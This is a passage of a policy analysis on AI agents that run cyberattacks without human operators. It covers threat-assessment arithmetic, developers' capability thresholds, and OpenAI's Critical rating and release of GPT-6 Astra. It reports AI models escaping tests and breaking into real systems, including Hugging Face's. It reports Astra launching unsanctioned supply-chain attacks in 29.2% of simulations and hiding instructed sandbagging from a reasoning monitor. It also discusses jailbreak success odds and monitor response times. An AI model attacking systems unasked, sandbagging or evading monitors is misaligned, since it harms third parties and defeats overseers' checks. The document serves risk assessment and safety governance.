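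Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity on video calls, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the hack was its use of the victim's AI. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model."

Segal's claim that people could have carried out those steps without AI is compatible with the other experts' suspicion that the attackers used it, perhaps to do the work faster or more convincingly. Neither claim is about whether an AI could have carried out the theft alone.

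The attack's speed doesn't show how much of the work humans did either. The thieves drained 233 million units of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, but an ordinary script can do that without a language model. The fake interviews, one of them a video call, suggest a lot of human work, though AI could have written some of the messages. The internal AI tool's logs, if Binance has them, would be better evidence, because they could show whether the attackers gave it one narrow request or let it work out how to reach the other computers.

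## What replacement changes in a threat assessment

A threat assessment estimates how much harm attackers are likely to do. It normally considers who wants to attack, what they can do, how often they can try, and what a successful attack costs the victim. A simple version multiplies these together:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

Britain faces attacks from states, criminals after money, politically driven "hacktivists" and insiders, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. These groups choose different victims. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power. Losses also vary widely. The 2025 attack on the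 carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy an estimated $2.5 billion, while attacks on M&S cost the retailer about $180 million (Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*).

Assistance and replacement change these terms in different ways:

| Term | With assistance | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to attack | Hardly changes | Motives stay the same, but people with a motive and no skill start to matter |
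| What they can do | Success rates rise, by an amount that depends on the operator | Everyone gets roughly the agent's own success rate |
| How often they can try | Each attempt takes fewer human hours | Human hours no longer limit the number of attempts |
| What a success costs the victim | Cheaper attempts make smaller victims worth attacking | The same, and one group can hit many victims at once |

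The second row assumes that unskilled people can run the agent about as well as RAND's researchers did, which nobody has yet tested in a trial.

### How many attacks a group can attempt

Uplift and residual human contribution both describe the success rate. Neither measures the number of attempts, which is where replacement can make the biggest difference. A group can't make more attempts than its people have time for, or more than it can pay for:

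attempts per month = the smaller of (operator hours ÷ human hours per attempt) and (budget ÷ computing cost per attempt)

A hypothetical group has 1,600 operator hours a month, equivalent to about ten full-time people, and a monthly computing budget of $500,000. It spends $200 on each attempt, a little more than the median cost AISI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Human hours per attempt | Attempts the staff have time for | Attempts the budget covers | Attempts per month |
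|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2,500 | 80 |
| 2 | 800 | 2,500 | 800 |
| 0 | No limit | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Cutting the human work per attempt from 20 hours to 2 lets the group make ten times as many attempts. It still spends less than a third of its computing budget, and it can make more attempts only by finding more people. Once an attempt needs no human work, the computing budget is the only limit, so doubling it doubles the number of attempts.

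With these figures, staff time stops being the limit once human work falls to about 38 minutes per attempt, so it doesn't have to reach zero. Anthropic's figures for two parts of the 2025 espionage campaign add up to between 7 and 30 minutes of human work, not counting preparation.

More attempts don't guarantee more break-ins, because the agent may do worse alone. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed when people spend two hours on them, and 10% succeed when the agent works alone. The group can put people on every attempt and get 240 break-ins from 800 attempts, or leave the agent alone and get 250 from 2,500. It does best by combining the two, with people on 800 attempts and none on the other 1,700:

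break-ins = 2,500 × 10% + 800 × (30% − 10%) = 410

The residual human contribution is 20 percentage points, so by this report's definition the agent hasn't replaced anyone. But the group would break into slightly more victims with no operators than with an operator on every attempt. An assessor who waited for the residual to reach zero before changing the threat estimate would be far too late for attackers who go after many targets.

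Replacing human operators entirely can cost more than keeping some human help. If operators cost $60 an hour, a break-in costs about $1,070 with two hours of human help per attempt and $2,000 without any. A group that could hire skilled people instantly would use that help. In practice, criminals can buy more computing faster and with less risk than they can recruit people.

### What the model leaves out

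The model treats every attempt as equal, but real targets differ. A group attacking 2,500 a month would soon use up the easy or valuable ones and have to return to victims where it had already failed. Harder targets would also cost more than $200 each to attack.

It does not account for how long an attempt takes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time per attempt on Zero Energy, 2,500 attempts a month would keep more than 50 agents running around the clock. That is affordable, but a company selling access to the model might notice that much use.

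The formula also omits wages. The ten operators would cost $96,000 a month at $60 an hour, and a group that dismissed them could spend that money on another 480 attempts. The formula counts only the human work within an attempt, so it would miss the five months the Binance thieves spent preparing unless the assessor included preparation in the hours per attempt.

### Limits that may remain

The figure of 2,500 attempts is therefore closer to a maximum than a forecast. Four other limits could keep the actual number well below it, and assessors should estimate each one separately.

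Attackers need access to a capable model, and ordinary customers can't switch off its safeguards as AISI did. However, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers already combine hacking software built for authorised testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. These attackers have a weaker model than the one AISI tested, so an assessor should use the weaker model's success rate. Developers' ability to restrict access is a matter for their release decisions.

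Defenders may respond to the increase in break-ins. In the invented example, the group made 24 a month when each attempt took 20 hours and 30% succeeded, and it makes 250 with the agent alone. Defenders would have to stop about 90% of those to bring the number back to 24. That would be difficult, but attacks by copies of one agent may be unusually easy to block in bulk if they all take the same route, as nearly all the successful AI users did in *Beyond Automation*.

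After breaking into a network, a criminal still has to find something valuable, negotiate with the victim or sell what was taken, and launder the proceeds. There is very little evidence on how much of this work an agent can do. If turning each break-in into a payment takes 40 human hours, the original group, without the agent's extra speed, could manage about 50 attempts and 15 payments a month. If the agent did all the hacking, the group could break into 250 networks, but its staff, working only on the later steps, could collect just 40 payments, less than three times as many as before. The group would presumably pick the richest 40 victims, so the loss per victim could also rise. This limit is much weaker for spies who only want documents and for vandals, who don't want payment.

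Fear of being caught can also hold attackers back, since every attempt may leave evidence. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the group, the total chance of exposure is about 8% after 80 attempts and 92% after 2,500. A cautious criminal might stop long before the money ran out. But a group that needs fewer people has fewer who could inform on it, and some attackers live where nobody will arrest them. For states, fear of retaliation probably matters more than fear of prison.

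### Whether AI helps defenders as much

So far, the model includes AI only on the attacker's side. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan argues that defenders will adopt it too. When easy-to-use hacking tools spread in the 2000s, people worried that anyone could break into systems. Attackers adopted the tools, but defenders also used them to test their own systems. The tools raised the baseline, and human skill still mattered. Tuncdogan expects the same pattern with AI, with a dangerous period before defenders adapt. After that, the advantage would go to the side with better human contributions, such as niche skills or operations that involve physical equipment.

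The best evidence for this view is the number of flaws software makers are now finding. Tuncdogan notes that a preview version of Claude Mythos reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Earlier research by RAND found that a privately discovered zero-day stayed useful for 6.9 years on average, so a maker who finds one first could deprive an attacker of years of use. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. British officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November.

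Governments have similar hopes. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* points to three uses that could keep defenders ahead: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

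Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, is less hopeful about automating the response. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes his argument. An attacker's agent can keep trying because it gets a clear signal when something works, which defensive work often lacks. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad defensive action can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

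In the attempts model, defenders are still in the row with human hours. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to approve each action, a team with 1,600 hours a month can approve at most 3,200 actions, however fast its agents work. Attackers in the bottom row have no equivalent limit.

Chismon's argument applies to some kinds of defence more than others. Finding a flaw in one's own software gives about as clear a signal as finding it in someone else's, and a maker can test a fix on a copy before releasing it. He also overlooks some of the attackers' difficulties, since agents without a flag to confirm success tend to exaggerate what they have found. But a fix does nothing until the people running the software install it, and record numbers of patches give them more to install. They also have less time to do so. NCSC had already warned in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation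 had shrunk to days.

So both sides may be right about different defenders. AI probably helps a large software maker at least as much as it helps the people attacking its products, but it helps a hospital with old equipment and a small IT team far less.

The attack figures are not yet enough to settle the dispute. On 24 November, NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin describes. Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Some of the reported attacks could be ones that the same people would previously have made without AI. To tell whether attackers are gaining an advantage over defenders, an assessor would need to know the total number of successful attacks and how quickly organisations install fixes. NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability". This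 is reassuring only for organisations whose old weaknesses have been fixed, because attackers can do more damage in total when attempts cost less, even if they use nothing new.

### How the British agency's assessment changed

NCSC has published views on AI and hacking since before agents could complete a whole attack. In its January 2024 assessment of uplift, NCSC expected AI to help attackers research victims and deceive employees, and to benefit some attackers more than others.

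NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, mostly assessed how AI would assist attackers. It forecast that attacks would become more frequent and more intense as AI improved existing methods, rather than through new kinds of attack. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and concluded that skilled people would have to stay involved. It expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It also expected criminals to offer AI hacking tools as a service, which would help novices "from a low base".

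On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The result had surprised the people who built the test. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The December positions in the table come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, which quotes the NCSC post at length.

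| | May 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without an operator | Unlikely to 2027 for advanced attacks | The most capable models found and carried out a complex attack in a test |
| Who can benefit most | Highly capable states | Comparable ability will likely reach open models during 2027 |
| Organisations at risk | Those that fail to keep pace | "Possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks |
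| Speed of patching | Attackers exploit disclosed flaws within days, and AI will shorten this | Patch systems that face the internet within hours |

The agency wrote that the test results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought the risk was greatest at organisations that don't meet the government's security standards, and that attacks like these would likely be detectable.

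The 2025 forecast did not quite fail. On the scale that British intelligence assessments use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25–35%, so the event would not have been a great surprise had it happened. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it is also weak evidence about advanced attacks on real organisations. The forecast had warned that "technical surprise is likely". It also predicted that attackers would mostly improve on existing methods, which fits what NCSC saw in November 2026.

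The judgement that skilled people would need to stay involved looks worst, because two models operated without them on a hardened network more than a year before the end of 2027. The claim about states will also look wrong if open models catch up next year, as NCSC now expects. One of the two documents is a formal assessment and the other is a blog post. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a formal assessment from November 2026, extends the agency's projections to 2028.

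NCSC now regards a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. One possible reason, under the attempts model, is that many organisations accept known weaknesses because they think no skilled attacker would target them. That was reasonable when an attack took 20 hours of an expert's time, but an attacker limited only by money has much less reason to skip them.

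### Harm that no user asked for

Every estimate above starts with a person who wants to attack. A model that can run an attack alone can also start one without being told to. This is a separate threat. OpenAI lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as two pathways to severe harm from Astra, each of which needs safeguards.

According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. The testers had asked the models only to complete the test.

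AISI then measured how often GPT-6 Astra would behave like this, in tests before the model's public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, describes the tests. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on, so it can harm people with no connection to the original target. The prompts asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could not access a real system.

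| Model | Simulations with unsanctioned supply-chain attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate was more than four times the older model's. AISI also found it higher than GPT-5.5's. Constantin (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's rate in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, and the German IT company ctsd reports the older model's in its article *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

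AISI had turned off the classifiers, separate programs meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. The rates therefore overstate what would get through in public use. They also depend on the scenarios, which AISI built to resemble the recent incidents. A model doing ordinary office work would have far fewer opportunities to attack anyone. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rates.

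OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This result and the seemingly opposite one can both be correct, because a model can break fewer rules on average across many situations and still break more in one, such as hacking tests, where breaking the rules can do a lot of damage.

An assessor can't add this threat to the attempts model by counting more attackers. The number of incidents depends on how much people use capable agents for legitimate work:

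incidents = authorised runs × share with unsanctioned attacks × success rate of those attacks

If companies made a million authorised runs a month, one in 10,000 runs led to an unsanctioned attack, and a tenth of those attacks succeeded, there would be 10 successful attacks a month with no attacker behind them. All three input figures are invented. The 29.2% can't be used as the rate of unsanctioned attacks because it comes from scenarios chosen to provoke the behaviour.

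Most of the limits on human attackers don't help here. Nobody has to make money from the break-in, and fear of prison doesn't restrain a model. Offering the model only to trusted customers doesn't remove the risk either, since they are the ones running the agents. Detection and response still work, and so does keeping an agent on a network from which it can't reach anyone else, though this is an option for the user of a legitimate agent and not for the victim of a criminal.

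## What replacement changes in a release decision

A developer with a new model must decide who may use it, for which tasks and under what supervision. Most large AI companies have published policies for this decision that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections. Some thresholds describe a model that helps people attack, and others describe a model that attacks alone, so the same test result can trigger one company's protections but not another's.

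### How companies word the two abilities

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by leading AI companies, compared its members' policies and found two common cyber thresholds. A model reaches the "non-expert uplift" threshold when it significantly helps people with little security skill carry out sophisticated attacks, and the "autonomous cyberattack" threshold when it carries out a whole attack without human help. None of the thresholds in the comparison mentions what people still add to an agent's work.

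| Company | Ability the cyber threshold covers | Skill of the people helped | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Assistance | Moderate, roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | Either | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Assistance | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Meta | Autonomy, in two of its three levels | – | – |
| Microsoft | Assistance | Low to medium, plus experts at the top level | Not stated |
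| OpenAI | Mostly autonomy | Not stated | Not stated |

Amazon's threshold is the easiest to test with an uplift trial because it specifies both the people and the baseline. Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, so a model that is poor at assisting people but works well as an agent still crosses it. But evaluators have to decide how much enhancement is significant.

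OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, and Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

| Threshold | Wording | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| High, general rule | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Either |
| High, example | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Autonomy |
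| High, example | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Autonomy |
| Critical, condition | Developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", all "without human intervention" | Autonomy |
| Critical, condition | Planning and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal" | Autonomy |

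Only the general rule for High can cover models that assist attackers without replacing them. A model that cut the human work per attack from 20 hours to 2 would remove a bottleneck, even if people still took part in every attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) interpreted High more loosely, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, although the framework has no such clause.

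OpenAI's High threshold for biology is much closer to what an uplift trial measures. A model meets it by giving novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a trial like RAND's could directly inform the decision about whether a model is High. In cyber, such a trial is relevant only to the general rule for High and can't show whether a model is Critical.

A model that can attack without help is a risk inside the company even before customers have it. At the High capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

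Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* once had separate cyber levels for autonomy and uplift. Version 3.1 (2026) has only "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

A single uplift level can still catch an autonomous model, because a novice who only types in a goal and starts a capable agent gets a large uplift. Evaluators would miss this uplift if they tested people with the model only as a chatbot. Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable scaffolds and computing budgets, which reduces that risk.

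An uplift level doesn't cover a model that attacks without being asked. Google DeepMind treats that separately as *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. For misuse, the company requires deployment safeguards only before external release, while OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies during development.

### Which test should inform which decision

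| Question | Test | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help people attack? | Uplift trial | Which help to refuse, and to whom |
| Can the model attack alone? | Agent with safeguards off | How to protect the model inside the company |
| Can an attacker use the product this way? | Deployed system with safeguards on | How widely to release it |

A trial that finds no uplift can't show that an autonomous model is safe to release, as the two RAND studies illustrate. Even a well-designed trial with agents could find no uplift among experts who already succeed every time, even though the model might do all their work and let each expert attack far more targets.

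If a model completes an attack with its safeguards off, the result is better evidence of what a thief could do with the model than of what an ordinary customer could do, because anyone who steals its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the company's monitoring. The result also shows what the model itself could do if it misbehaved in a test. Both are reasons for strong internal security, even if the public product reliably refuses to help with attacks.

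The residual human contribution can help a developer decide how to vet customers. If experts add a lot to the agent, a malicious expert is much more dangerous than a malicious novice. If they add almost nothing, the two are about equally dangerous, so the developer gains little by asking how skilled a customer is. It should instead check who the customer is and which systems they have permission to test.

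Replacement also makes spending limits more useful. The hypothetical group in the threat assessment could pay for 2,500 attempts a month at $200 each. If the developer capped each account at $5,000 a month, the group would need 100 accounts to spend its $500,000. When each attempt took 20 hours of human work, the group could make only 80 attempts a month. Those cost $16,000, so four accounts would have been enough.

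### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it to the public two days later. The company had begun to add protections almost four weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
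| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the August statement on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than proof, but a sensible one for starting protections. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, Astra would have spent another 25 days in development under weaker controls.

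It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It paused some work, moved other work to stricter controls, and restarted the large run four days before the formal rating. That would comply with the rule if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But the 2025 framework left that standard for later, and OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether it complied.

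#### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests designed to measure autonomy. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents. The experts could supervise it for safety and check its results, but could not suggest ideas or tell it where to look.

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an account with limited access to a hardened operating system and gained greater control of the system in less than 12 hours.

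People made one important contribution to the browser test when they noticed the missing protections and sent Astra back to work. In an intervention log, this would count as judging results. An automatic check of the browser version might have done the same, but without either, Astra could have stopped with an attack that failed on ordinary users' browsers.

OpenAI also tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another from its training data. On a separate test of 22 isolated software components, where all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra broke into 10 components and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

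Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The system card says there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 8% of the time, so these failures are weak evidence that Astra can't attack the best-protected products.

OpenAI's detailed public evidence for success against "many hardened" systems therefore consists mainly of one unnamed browser and one unnamed operating system, which is weak evidence if "many" is read strictly. I still think OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating, because unnecessary delays and restrictions would have done less harm than leaving a dangerous model poorly protected. AISI's Zero Energy result later supported the rating, although that network had no active defenders.

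A low score would have been less convincing, because Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would choose to sandbag. Even so, a low score from a model that can hide sandbagging does little to rule out an ability, though a high score is still strong evidence of one.

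#### Controls during development

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls OpenAI added after some of its models other than Astra escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from its other networks. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

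OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An hour is fast enough to interrupt attacks like those on the browser and operating system, which took many hours to develop. It may be too slow if the model has already found a way in and needs only minutes to use it.

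#### What customers can do with Astra

OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. The system card shows how much difference this access makes to the share of legitimate security tasks that Astra completes:

| Task | Default product | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
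| Imitating an attacker in an authorised test | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A criminal with a stolen defender's account could do far more than a customer using the default product, so someone who saw only the results for Daybreak Blue, or only those for the default product, would greatly misjudge the other case.

These results are also for people who ask openly, and an attacker would more likely try a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

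The real figure could be much higher or lower. Attempts aren't independent, since a prompt that fails once will often fail again and a good jailbreak may work on many requests. The product has other safeguards, including separate programs that block dangerous answers and account reviews that can lead to a ban.

OpenAI tested these safeguards together with the model. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added defences against them. Four outside companies, which could see where in the system each attempt had failed, found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. These tests are the most relevant evidence for a public release. But OpenAI acknowledges that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any such model. Its monitor for misaligned behaviour also runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

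### A different decision for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. AISI's results suggest that Astra is the stronger attacker, yet OpenAI made it available to many more people and relied on restricting what most customers could do with it.

Safeguards on a public model have to withstand everyone who tries to get around them. If 100,000 people try and one in 10,000 finds a reliable way, ten people can use the model's full abilities. A developer that limits access to a few dozen partners has far fewer people to watch, but a single compromised account could give an attacker nearly all of the model's abilities.

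Restricting a model also gives defenders only limited time. If downloadable models reach the same ability six months later, attackers will no longer need the restricted one. The value of those months depends on how many flaws defenders fix during them.

OpenAI has since combined the two approaches. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised version of Astra in November, available by application. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only selected customers could use it at first. OpenAI rated two cheaper models related to Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High instead of Critical and gave them the same safeguards as its previous generation of models.

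### Disputes over thresholds and access

#### How many systems are "many"?

Companies use words such as "many", "hardened", "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what counts as significant uplift, and that there is little agreement on best practice in security.

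The vagueness has some advantages. A fixed list of products would soon be out of date, and a company could train its model to do badly on those products. A broad rule also lets a company act on evidence that nobody anticipated, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

A company could keep the broad rule and still commit to a specific test before each evaluation. For example, it might choose ten current products, have outsiders confirm that they are hardened, and treat the model as Critical if it breaks into at least three without help. The company could still rate the model Critical if it broke into fewer, but would have to explain a lower rating if it broke into three or more. The company could keep the products' names secret until after the test.

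#### Should developers judge their own models?

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. Google DeepMind also makes the final judgement internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's framework, criticises its limited accountability to outsiders.

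The Astra case partly answers this criticism. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating even though an outside tester had reported no success on fully hardened targets, and it also delayed training and paid for extensive monitoring. A company that always interpreted results in its own favour would probably have chosen the lower rating of High.

But the rating didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. The release depended on the judgement that the safeguards were good enough, and the full report behind that judgement is private. Outsiders therefore have much better evidence about Astra's ability than about whether OpenAI was right to release it. An independent reviewer could read the confidential report, test the deployed system and publish a conclusion without revealing anything useful to attackers.

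#### Should a rival's release lower the bar?

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a similarly capable public model has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may also take that into account, because its own release would add less risk.

Google DeepMind in effect uses two baselines. In the earlier example, the new model added 50 points over web search and ordinary tools, which might take it past the uplift level. But it added only 8 points over a downloadable model, which might make the release acceptable.

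That reasoning is sound for one release, but over several it runs into the "boiling frog" problem, this time with no single company responsible for the total risk. Replacement adds another problem, because two models with the same success rate can be unequally dangerous. If the new model costs half as much per attempt, an attacker limited only by money can make twice as many attempts.

A rival's release could justify looser access to a developer's own model if attackers can already get the same autonomous ability from the rival at a similar cost and with no stronger safeguards. It does not justify monitoring the developer's model less closely inside the company, because a competitor's product does not stop that model from misbehaving.

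#### Does restriction harm defenders?

Defenders often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it, and Astra's default product completes hardly any requests for such demonstrations. OpenAI said before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI could give defenders an advantage for a brief period, the "defender's window". If capable models reach defenders too late, attackers may already have similar ones.

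People without access to a restricted model can still get some of its benefits. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Once Mozilla fixes them, everyone who updates the browser is safer.

But someone has to test a hospital's network or a small company's website individually, and the organisations that run these systems are often the least able to complete an application. Developers could help by giving access to security firms that serve many small clients, but each firm would then become a valuable target for account thieves. I think the case for restricting exploit work is strong if verification is quick and doesn't favour large organisations.

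### From findings to protections

The table lists suggested protections for four possible findings. "Policy" marks a written company policy or something OpenAI announced for Astra. "Inference" marks a recommendation that follows from the evidence and arguments above. Companies' existing rules are most detailed for models that can attack hardened targets. They are less detailed for models that can attack only weak targets, although these models could also do a lot of damage because weak targets are so common.

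| Finding | Access | Monitoring | Internal security | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Policy: Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable for release | Inference: ordinary checks for misuse | Inference: the company's normal security | Policy: Google DeepMind reassesses versions with meaningful new abilities. Inference: retest when a better scaffold appears |
| Assistance only | Policy: Google DeepMind requires acceptable remaining risk before releasing a model at its uplift level. Inference: refuse help with the steps where trials found uplift | Policy: OpenAI may restrict accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help | Policy: at its uplift level, Google DeepMind recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals | Inference: run each new model alone on the tasks from the trial |
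| Autonomy on weak targets | Inference: apply OpenAI's High safeguards even if the targets aren't "reasonably hardened", and cap spending per account | Inference: look across accounts for many attacks running at once | Policy: at High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Inference: apply them here too | Inference: test the model on hardened networks and against active defenders |
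| Autonomy on hardened targets | Policy: OpenAI blocks most exploit work by default and opens it to verified defenders in stages | Policy: OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools inside and outside the company, with some gaps in coverage | Policy: OpenAI halts development until it has specified Critical safeguards. Inference: begin when the company can't rule this ability out | Policy: OpenAI keeps testing for jailbreaks after release. Inference: retest the deployed system whenever the model, safeguards or access rules change |
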